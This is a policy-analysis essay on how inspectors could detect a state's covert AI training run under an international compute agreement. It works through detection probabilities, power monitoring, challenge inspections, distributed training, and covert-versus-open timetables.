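Suppose a country has 20,000 factories, warehouses, power stations and data centers that could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and exactly one of them does. The verifier starts with a test that is practical to run on all of them, such as a computer search of satellite images for unexplained cooling equipment. The test has a 90% chance of flagging the site with the chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

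The second test takes more work, so the verifier uses it only on the flagged sites. Analysts might check, for example, whether a factory's raw material imports fit the output it reports. This test flags the real site 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others. All four rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones against a state that was hiding something.

| Stage | Innocent sites on the list | Chance that the real site is on the list | Chance that any one listed site is the real one |
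|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 19,999 | 100% | 0.005% |
| After the first test | About 200 | 90% | 0.4% |
| After the second test | About 10 | 72% | 7% |

The last column depends on how much more likely the real site is than an innocent one to fail each test. It is 90 times as likely to fail the first (90% against 1%) and 16 times as likely to fail the second (80% against 5%). Failing both tests multiplies the odds that a site is the real one by 1,440, from 1:20,000 to about 1:14, a probability of roughly 7%.

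This shorter list has a 28% chance of omitting the real site. A third test as good as the second would leave only about one site, with a 54% chance of being the right one, but it would raise the chance of having lost the real site to 42%. A verifier that waits for stronger evidence before acting will therefore miss more violations.

The 7% also holds only if a hidden site exists. A verifier might believe this because chips are missing from the register or an informant has reported them. If the verifier thought there was only a one in ten chance that the state was hiding anything, each remaining site would have about a 0.7% chance of being the hidden one.

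### What a 7% chance justifies

If the verifier publicly accused the owner of one of the remaining sites, it would be wrong about 14 times out of 15. If it inspected all of them, it would make about ten unnecessary visits and have a 72% chance of finding the covert run. An unnecessary visit takes a few days and causes some embarrassment, but a false accusation could drive a state out of the agreement.

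If the inspectors found nothing, they should turn next to the roughly 190 sites that failed only the first test. Those sites would then account for 64% of the remaining probability.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or organization more closely, and then demands more intrusive checks. After that, it can demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or impose partial penalties. A shutdown would do little about a hidden site, because the verifier could confirm the shutdown only at clusters it already knew about. A request for clarification would warn the owner, but the owner could not remove the cooling equipment for 130 MW overnight.

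The same paper suggests that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable, but states may also refuse in order to protect lawful secrets. Suppose a state would refuse a visit 80% of the time if it were hiding a run and 10% if it were not. A refusal would raise the probability that one of the remaining sites hides a run from 7% to about 36%, which is still below even odds but is a reason to press harder.

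### When tests fail together

The calculation multiplied the error rates of the two tests, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Innocent sites may fail both tests for the same reason. A cold store, for example, has large cooling units and a flat load because its refrigeration runs all night. If the second test looked for flat loads, and half of the 200 wrongly flagged sites failed it too, 100 innocent sites would remain. Each site on the list would have a 0.7% chance of being the real one.

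A more serious problem for an agreement between states is that one government can undermine several checks at once. Suppose the verifier checks meter readings, permits, fuel sales and the local press, and each check would reveal the site 70% of the time if no one had tampered with the evidence. If the four checks were independent, they would all miss the site less than 1% of the time. But a government that controls the utility, the permit office and the press can falsify or suppress the evidence for all four.

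If the verifier thinks there is an even chance that the government has done this, its chance of missing the site is just over 50%. A fifth check of the same kind would hardly change that. A check outside the government's control that detected the site only 40% of the time would reduce it to about 30%. Weak evidence from a satellite or a trade partner can therefore be more useful than another detailed record from the host state.

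The host state can't alter foreign satellite images, exporters' customs records or readings from a neighboring country's grid, but it can influence what they show. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is right when the utility is honest. But the state can defeat both methods by locating the training run at a large factory, which has a lawful reason for its electricity use and cooling towers.

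Hiding from one detection method sometimes increases the risk of being caught by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an underwater data center. Satellites might not detect it, but the owner might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could report the project.

### What an agreement could add

Shared meter data would help most if the host state couldn't alter it. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA uses uniquely numbered seals that show whether someone has tampered with a container of nuclear material. Inspectors could similarly seal electricity meters at the substations that supply large users. Teague and colleagues suggest that the parties could also let each other place small underwater microphones where someone might build a seabed data center.

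*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates what trusted meter data could achieve in the United States against a run split among many clusters of 16 H100s. That is the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered. With cooling, each cluster draws about 26 kW. A cluster with its own meter would stand out because its load is unusually flat. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a similarly flat load.

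The owner would therefore have to hide each cluster behind the meter of a much larger user. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of these sites for two years. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of the 235,000 sites a year, chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

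The number is manageable because finding any one of the 130 clusters would expose the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year, or about 40,000 if the owner could also use hosts far larger than necessary. To have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden site among 20,000 candidates, they would need to make 19,000 random visits. Random inspections are therefore a good defense against a widely scattered run, but to find a concentrated one, inspectors need tests that narrow the list first.

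Parshall's rule for choosing hosts is less convincing for large sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW, and he finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States big enough to hide it. By the same rule, the 130 MW site would need a 650 MW host. But a factory that has secretly stopped production can supply all its power to the computers, so a 130 MW factory would be enough.

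The best precedent for shared meter data comes from British Columbia, Canada, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, an average load of 97 MW. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with customers' metered use. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, and reports that the utility reduced the theft by more than 80%. But BC Hydro was the victim and wanted to find the thieves, whereas a state utility might help to hide a training run.

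An agreement could also require each party to declare every large electricity user and what it does with the power. Suppose reliable declarations allowed the verifier to rule out 18,000 of the 20,000 candidates. The same two tests would then leave about one innocent site on the list, and each listed site would have a 42% chance of being the real one. But a false declaration could remove the real site from the list, so the verifier should rule out a site only when outside evidence supports the declaration.

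Challenge inspections would let the verifier act on its shortlist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The other state has no right to refuse. It can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let them onto the site. In that time a crew might truck away many of the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 H100s, but it couldn't remove the substation and cooling equipment without leaving obvious traces.

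No member of the convention has ever used this right. One likely reason is that requesting such an inspection amounts to an accusation and may reveal how the accuser learned of the site. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes a similar reluctance to share evidence. The US military came close to confirming a new field of Chinese missile silos only after outsiders published commercial satellite images of it, possibly to protect its own sources.

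A yearly quota of inspections that need no justification would avoid much of this difficulty. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, though only at declared sites. Eighteen visits would cover the whole shortlist in the example and leave about seven more, some of which could go to randomly chosen sites so that a visit wouldn't necessarily imply suspicion.

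Grid measurements sometimes identify a district but not a specific building. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, offers a model for such cases because it would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as feasible now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring matters less at a hidden site than at a declared one, since finding the chips at a hidden site would itself prove a violation.

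Whistleblowers could point inspectors directly to the site. Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum, which would protect them from their own government better than a cash reward would. If 300 people knew about a project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it. With 50 people, the chance would be 39%. These figures again assume that each person's decision is independent, but people who work under the same surveillance and fear the same punishment may all keep quiet.

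How much certainty to demand from these measures is a political decision. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. War on the Rocks points out that each number was a government's judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

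Under Parshall's simple rule, a rational state cheats if its expected gain from escaping detection is greater than its expected penalty for being caught. With the example's 72% chance of discovery, the threat of a penalty would deter a state only if it valued the secret model at less than about 2.6 times that penalty. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might well accept those odds.

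### How far specialists trust these methods

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues included energy monitoring among ten verification methods and acknowledged that none is foolproof. They compared the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. But their evidence consists mainly of precedents from other fields and an example of how someone might evade each method. It doesn't show how often several methods would fail together. For example, a data center inside a power plant might escape energy monitoring and also be hard to recognize from above, because the plant has its own cooling equipment.

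*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more ambitious and describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. The first is security features built into AI chips. Two more use devices attached to computers, which record either network traffic or physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

The paper also says that a system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If the rule is a cap on the computing power a state may own, the verifier only has to check for hidden clusters. Devices attached to declared computers can't reveal an undeclared cluster. Chips that can't run without approval could help, but most existing chips have no such lock.

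For chips that a state has already hidden, the useful layers among the six are therefore mostly those that rely on people and intelligence, plus an attempt to trace where old chips went. The three methods that rely on people are not fully independent, because a state could defeat all of them by using a small, closely watched staff. The paper calls their effectiveness unclear. It treats satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

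Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because a state could split a run among small sites. Also, fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to hide some. Most of those data centers contain no AI chips, so inspectors would waste many visits. These are good arguments for tracking new chips, but they are weaker for existing ones, of which Koopmanschap and Barten expect perhaps a million to remain unaccounted for.

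Scher and Thiergart also warn that military reactors could supply hidden power. They count at least 100 US naval reactors and put their electrical output at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. That figure seems too high, since most naval reactors mainly drive propellers. Their warning is stronger when applied to military bases in general. A base can have its own power supply without arousing suspicion, and a state would be least willing to admit inspectors there.

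They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and the two methods support each other better than their argument suggests. By their figures, the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years new chips could do the hidden fleet's work with only about 32 MW. If chip tracking keeps new chips away from the hidden site, its owner still needs 130 MW, so power monitoring would stay useful for longer.

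Specialists disagree most about whether a verifier could find a hidden site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls large-scale computing power detectable, because clusters and data centers are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that as sites get smaller, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Their physical reasons are sound, though the satellite test behind their 10 MW limit was small. They also assume that the other two parts, tracking new chips and controlling declared ones, would work as planned.

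Their conclusion that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents is probably right, but it is a modest claim, because even a verifier with a 95% chance of finding such a site couldn't rule one out. They don't estimate how likely a state would be to succeed in hiding one.

Parshall appears to contradict Koopmanschap and Barten by concluding that power data can often reveal clusters as small as 25 kW. But he assumes that the meter readings have not been falsified, and he leaves out sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider an owner that may both generate its own power and control the utility. Their disagreement with Parshall is therefore mainly about who controls the measurements. For sites on the grid, an agreement could change that by giving inspectors their own sealed meters.

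## Comparing the timetable of a covert run with that of an open one

A verifier who needs a year to find a hidden data center will not stop a run that takes a month. The length of a run depends mainly on how many chips the state can power at once, and secrecy limits that number. In the example, the state can train on all 500,000 of its H100-equivalents if it breaks out openly, but on only 100,000 if it trains covertly at one site drawing 130 megawatts (MW).

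### Power for an open breakout

The open state needs no new electricity at first, because its declared data halls already draw 650 MW. It can clear the chips of other work and start training within hours or days.

A state that trains its AI openly can also expand quickly, because it no longer cares who notices. It can put its data centers ahead of other customers on the grid, seize turbines that other buyers have ordered, and close factories, which can free hundreds of megawatts within weeks.

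Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a training run the United States could complete if a national project took over private companies' AI chips and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. By the end of 2027, the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about 100 days. The run would be 500 times as large as the largest known when they wrote. The hidden site would need about 80 years to complete it, even using the same fast 8-bit arithmetic.

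Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants in 2027. The government could also enlarge a site a company was already building, such as the one in Abilene, Texas. It could take power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Bringing Abilene up to 7.4 gigawatts would take less than 3% of the state's generating capacity.

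The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low, since it comes to only 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Berg and Ho reasonably expect chips to become 40% more efficient each year, but they also assume 40% utilization and appear to have reduced the electricity in proportion. A chip that performs 40% of its rated operations still draws most of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts. Meta's figures for Nvidia's GB200 chips give almost 20 gigawatts. That is about 4% of average American electricity use, so the government could still find that much power, but other customers would notice.

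Other researchers are more pessimistic about power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer could need 9 gigawatts by 2030, and expects power to be the main limit on growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* says anyone relying on new power stations would have to plan three to five years ahead. But these studies mostly consider companies that have to buy power and wait for it. A government in open breakout can take power from existing users, so Berg and Ho's approach fits that case better.

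Since mid-2025, private companies have built much of the capacity that then seemed to require a national effort. The large AI data centers on Epoch AI's worldwide list now have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. A government breaking out now would therefore depend less on emergency construction than Berg and Ho assumed. But new gas plants have become harder to get because turbine makers have sold years of output in advance.

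The open state does not have to bring all this power to one place either. An earlier study that Rahman (2026) cites in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes 23 large data centers working together over 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, with a total load of 10 gigawatts. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power without any new power stations.

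### How long a run takes

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If H100s achieve 40% of that in real training, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Dividing the number of operations in a run by this rate gives its length in seconds.

| Size of the run | 10 MW (7,700 H100s) | 130 MW (100,000 H100s) | Open breakout at 650 MW (500,000 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
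| 10^25 FLOP | 38 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 year | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 years | About 10 months | 2 months |
| 10^28 FLOP | About 100 years | 8 years | 19 months |

These times depend on how well the state uses its chips. If it reached half of their rated speed, the 10^27 run would take the hidden site just under eight months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve every time in the table. But the table covers only the final run. Berg and Ho point out that developers first do smaller trial runs to find problems, and that these take time even when chips are plentiful.

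Under the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, power hardly limits a covert run, since even a 1 MW site would reach the cap in just over five weeks. A verifier enforcing such a cap has to rely on finding unregistered chips.

The larger runs are easier to judge by comparison with known models. According to Rahman, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25. The hidden site could do that much computation in 6 and 19 days, respectively. It would need nearly four months to match xAI's Grok 3, which took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by Berg and Ho's figures.

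Today's largest runs are probably well beyond that. If they have grown fourfold each year since Grok 3 appeared in early 2025, they are now around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take the hidden site about four years and the open state less than ten months. Epoch AI has projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. A covert run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore produce nothing exceptional in a world without an agreement, but it could produce the strongest model if everyone else had stopped at 10^25 FLOP.

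### How small a site could be

A state could try to hide a large training run by using a small site for longer, but this stops being worthwhile beyond a certain length. If algorithms and chips keep improving, a very long run will achieve less than a shorter one that starts later and uses the improved versions.

Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting. The limit in years is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 50% a year counts as 0.41. At the present pace, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict agreement computing power per dollar would grow by 6% a year, algorithmic efficiency by 50% and spending by 3%, which would raise the limit to about 740 days, or two years.

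To finish within 740 days, a covert run needs at least about 5 MW of power for 10^26 FLOP, 51 MW for 10^27, and 510 MW for 10^28. Satellites start to miss ordinary data centers below 10 MW, so a state can keep its site under that level if it trains a 10^26 FLOP model, but not a 10^27 one.

The time limit is somewhat longer for a hidden fleet that never receives new chips or a bigger budget, because its operator has less to gain by waiting. If only algorithms improve, at 50% a year, the limit is about two and a half years, and the 10^27 run needs at least 42 MW.

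### Whether a smaller site is safer

A large site is more likely to attract attention on any given day, but a small site has to stay hidden for longer. Suppose that over a year of operation, a verifier has a 60% chance of discovering a 130 MW site and a 10% chance of discovering a 10 MW site. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures only illustrate how size and time interact.

The larger site has a 93% chance (0.4 raised to the power 29/365) of going undetected through a 29-day run, so the verifier has a 7% chance of finding it. The smaller site needs just over a year for the same run, and the verifier has a 10% chance of finding it in that time. In this case the state gains nothing by choosing the smaller site.

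Shrinking the site reduces the risk of discovery during the run only if the discovery rate falls by a larger factor than the run lengthens. Here the run takes 13 times as long. If discoveries come at random, a 60% yearly chance of discovery at the larger site corresponds to a rate of 0.92 a year, and a 10% chance at the 10 MW site to a rate of 0.105, so the rate falls only about ninefold. The two sites would be equally risky if the yearly chance at 10 MW were just under 7%.

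Including construction time changes the comparison. Suppose the state takes a year to prepare the larger site and six months to prepare the smaller one, with the same yearly chances of discovery during that time.

| Run | 130 MW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, training only | 7% | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP, with construction | 63% | 15% |
| 10^27 FLOP, training only | 52% | 66% |
| 10^27 FLOP, with construction | 81% | 68% |

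The larger site's shorter training run no longer protects it, because the state has already been exposed to detection for a year before training starts. The smaller site is now much safer for a 10^26 run. It is also slightly safer for a 10^27 run, but only because the calculation allows that run to last ten years, which no sensible state would choose.

Real construction times vary widely. Epoch AI gives around two years for OpenAI's data center at Abilene, which is far larger than the hidden site. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in just over four months, though Berg and Ho say that even 16 months would normally be very impressive for such a project. If the state built as fast as xAI, the verifier would have a 31% chance of discovering the 10^26 run at 130 MW. If construction took two years, the chance would be 85%. A verifier may well learn more during construction than during the month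 of training.

That advantage disappears if the state finishes the site before the agreement takes effect, so each party should also have to declare the large halls and power connections it built in the previous few years.

The calculation also uses the same chance of discovery for every year, although a site that has gone unnoticed for two years is probably well hidden. Its chance of discovery should then be lower in the third year than in the first. The compounded figures therefore somewhat overstate the risk of long runs.

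The verifier must also discover the site early enough to act. If it takes 30 days to get from the first suspicion to stopping the computers, a 29-day run will finish even if the verifier notices it on the first day. The completed model fits on a few hard drives, so the state can move it elsewhere. A late discovery may still justify penalties, but it doesn't undo the training.

Secrecy forces a smaller and slower run, but electricity is only part of the reason. A state with spare turbines and a gas line could power the hidden site within weeks. It loses more time because it can't use its declared chips and data halls. A covert 10^27 FLOP run would take about 22 months, including a year of construction, whereas an open one would take two months.

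In return, the covert state gets a head start. When a state breaks out openly, its rivals can resume their own training the same week, and a rival with as many chips would finish at about the same time. The rivals can also use the two months to impose sanctions or attack the data centers. If the covert run succeeds, the rivals are still observing the cap when the run ends.

### Spreading the run over many small sites

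New training methods reduce the need for very fast links between chips. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and combine their results. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training these methods could support over ordinary internet connections, with no site above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

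He finds that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold he considers. The necessary hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second by more than 120.

At 10^25 FLOP, a scattered run costs about three times as much as a concentrated one. If the cost of concentrated runs rises in proportion to their size, the scattered 10^26 run costs nearly forty times as much. It also produces a worse model, because each small site has too little memory to hold a model of the best size for such a long run. Rahman estimates that the model would be only as good as one from a well-planned, concentrated run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run.

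Scattering is therefore a serious threat to a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but a poor way to compete with the strongest models. The estimate for a 10^26 FLOP run extrapolates about two-hundredfold from the largest published run using these methods, which reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers the general finding robust but accepts that precise values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Better methods could also make scattered training cheaper than he expects.

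Rahman's results make random inspections look more useful against a scattered 10^26 run. Parshall assumed that such a run would need about 130 small clusters for two years, which is roughly right if spreading the chips across sites doesn't make them less efficient. Rahman's simulator gives more than 4,000 clusters. If all of them were among Parshall's 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would need fewer than 200 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with more than 5,000 visits if there were 130 clusters.

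Using many sites also means that more people could talk and more accidents could happen. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of discovery per year, and the discoveries were independent, at least one of 4,000 sites would almost certainly be discovered within two years. With the few dozen sites needed for 10^25, the chance of any being discovered in that time would be less than 10%.

Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, because the connections carry little data and the owner can disguise them. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and allowing challenge inspections. He also proposes that the treaty count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing power. He estimates that counting memory would raise the cost of a scattered 10^25 run by roughly half and require about five times as many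 sites for a model of the same quality. MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, reports in its summary of the work, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), that it has added this limit to the draft.

These measures work better against companies than against states. Rahman rates chip tracking with location checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programs rate high against private evaders but low against states. Inspectors who find one site should try to visit other suspected sites at the same time, since training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some of their computers.

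### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed recent description of how a state might run a covert project is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay the development of superintelligence. One supplement, "Covert AI Projects", estimates how much of the world's AI computing power a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 0.5%, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%.

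In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at that time, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the declared research capacity. The paper's median estimate of the fleet a state could divert is larger, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection.

Diverting half a million chips is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. But the smugglers only had to deceive sellers and export officials, not keep the chips running at a secret site while another government searched for it.

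The estimate is based more on the chips a state could divert than on electricity. In the scenario, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would draw 650 MW, five times the load of the hidden site. Chips as efficient as the GB200 would need about 365 MW. Either load would take the output of a large dam or a substantial share of a very large one.

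A dam would defeat several of the usual checks because it burns no fuel, its power need not cross the public grid, and the river can carry away the computers' heat. Generating 650 MW at a dam 100 meters high takes about 740 cubic meters of water a second. If the computers released all their heat into that water, it would warm by only about 0.2°C, too little for a thermal satellite to detect reliably.

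The verifier could instead compare the electricity the dam sells with what the river's flow could generate. Satellites can measure the level of a reservoir, and a country downstream may have its own flow gauges. A gap of 650 MW would be large at most dams, though operators sometimes release water without generating power. If the dam had previously supplied the public grid, other power stations would also have to replace what the computers took. Construction could also reveal the hall, unless the state built it along with the dam and passed off the digging as part of the same project.

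If the project escaped all this, it could train as fast as the open state in the example. Yet even in ten years it would perform fewer operations than Berg and Ho's national project could in 100 days. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan reports the view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan's authors expect such a project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That account assumes 1.5% of the world's chips remain hidden, slightly above their 80% interval, so it is close to a worst case.

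This reassurance depends on the declared projects continuing to grow. *AI 2040* allows them to grow under supervision. If an agreement instead stopped or dismantled large declared clusters, a hidden fleet of 500,000 or even 100,000 chips could be among the most powerful clusters left.

One co-author estimates about a 20% chance that, within the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the declared ones or is on course to. Another estimates a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens in that time. Both figures are personal judgements, but they imply that an open breakout deserves at least as much preparation as a hidden one.

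In the scenario, new American data centers would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada to guard against an open breakout. Each country could destroy its own computers but would struggle to defend them against the other. A state that left the agreement would lose most of the data halls and power that make an open breakout fast. It is hard to imagine either government accepting this soon, but the proposal addresses a problem that power monitoring cannot solve.

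### How better algorithms shorten the timetable

Better algorithms weaken all these estimates. The table shows how long a 10 MW site would need to do what takes 10^26 FLOP today if algorithms improve threefold a year, as they have historically, or by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a strict agreement.

| When the run starts | If algorithms improve 50% a year | If they improve threefold a year |
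|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 year | 1 year |
| In two years | 5.5 months | 6 weeks |
| In four years | 2.5 months | 5 days |

At a 10% yearly chance of discovery, a six-week run would have only about a 1% chance of being found during training. Instead of shortening the run, the state could use a smaller site. With a threefold yearly improvement, a 1 MW site could do the same work in a year after about two years of progress. With a 50% yearly improvement, reaching that point would take nearly six years.

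Once a few scattered research computers of an ordinary kind could train a dangerous model, neither side could be confident that the other wasn't hiding some. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason not to delay AI for too long. It is also a strong objection to relying on power data indefinitely, though much depends on whether the covert project can obtain the algorithms that make such training possible. A small, isolated team has few chips for experiments and may have to wait for discoveries made elsewhere.

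*AI 2040* proposes publishing AI research so that governments and outside scientists can supervise it, but a covert project could read it too. One author estimates that covert projects could then use 38% of total progress, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. *AI 2040* therefore prefers that declared projects improve by adding chips, which are easier to keep out of a hidden site than ideas.

An agreement that does not restrict algorithmic progress would have to keep lowering its compute cap to hold AI ability at the same level. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^25 after about two years. The smallest practical site for breaking the cap would then shrink from about 5 MW to about 0.5 MW.
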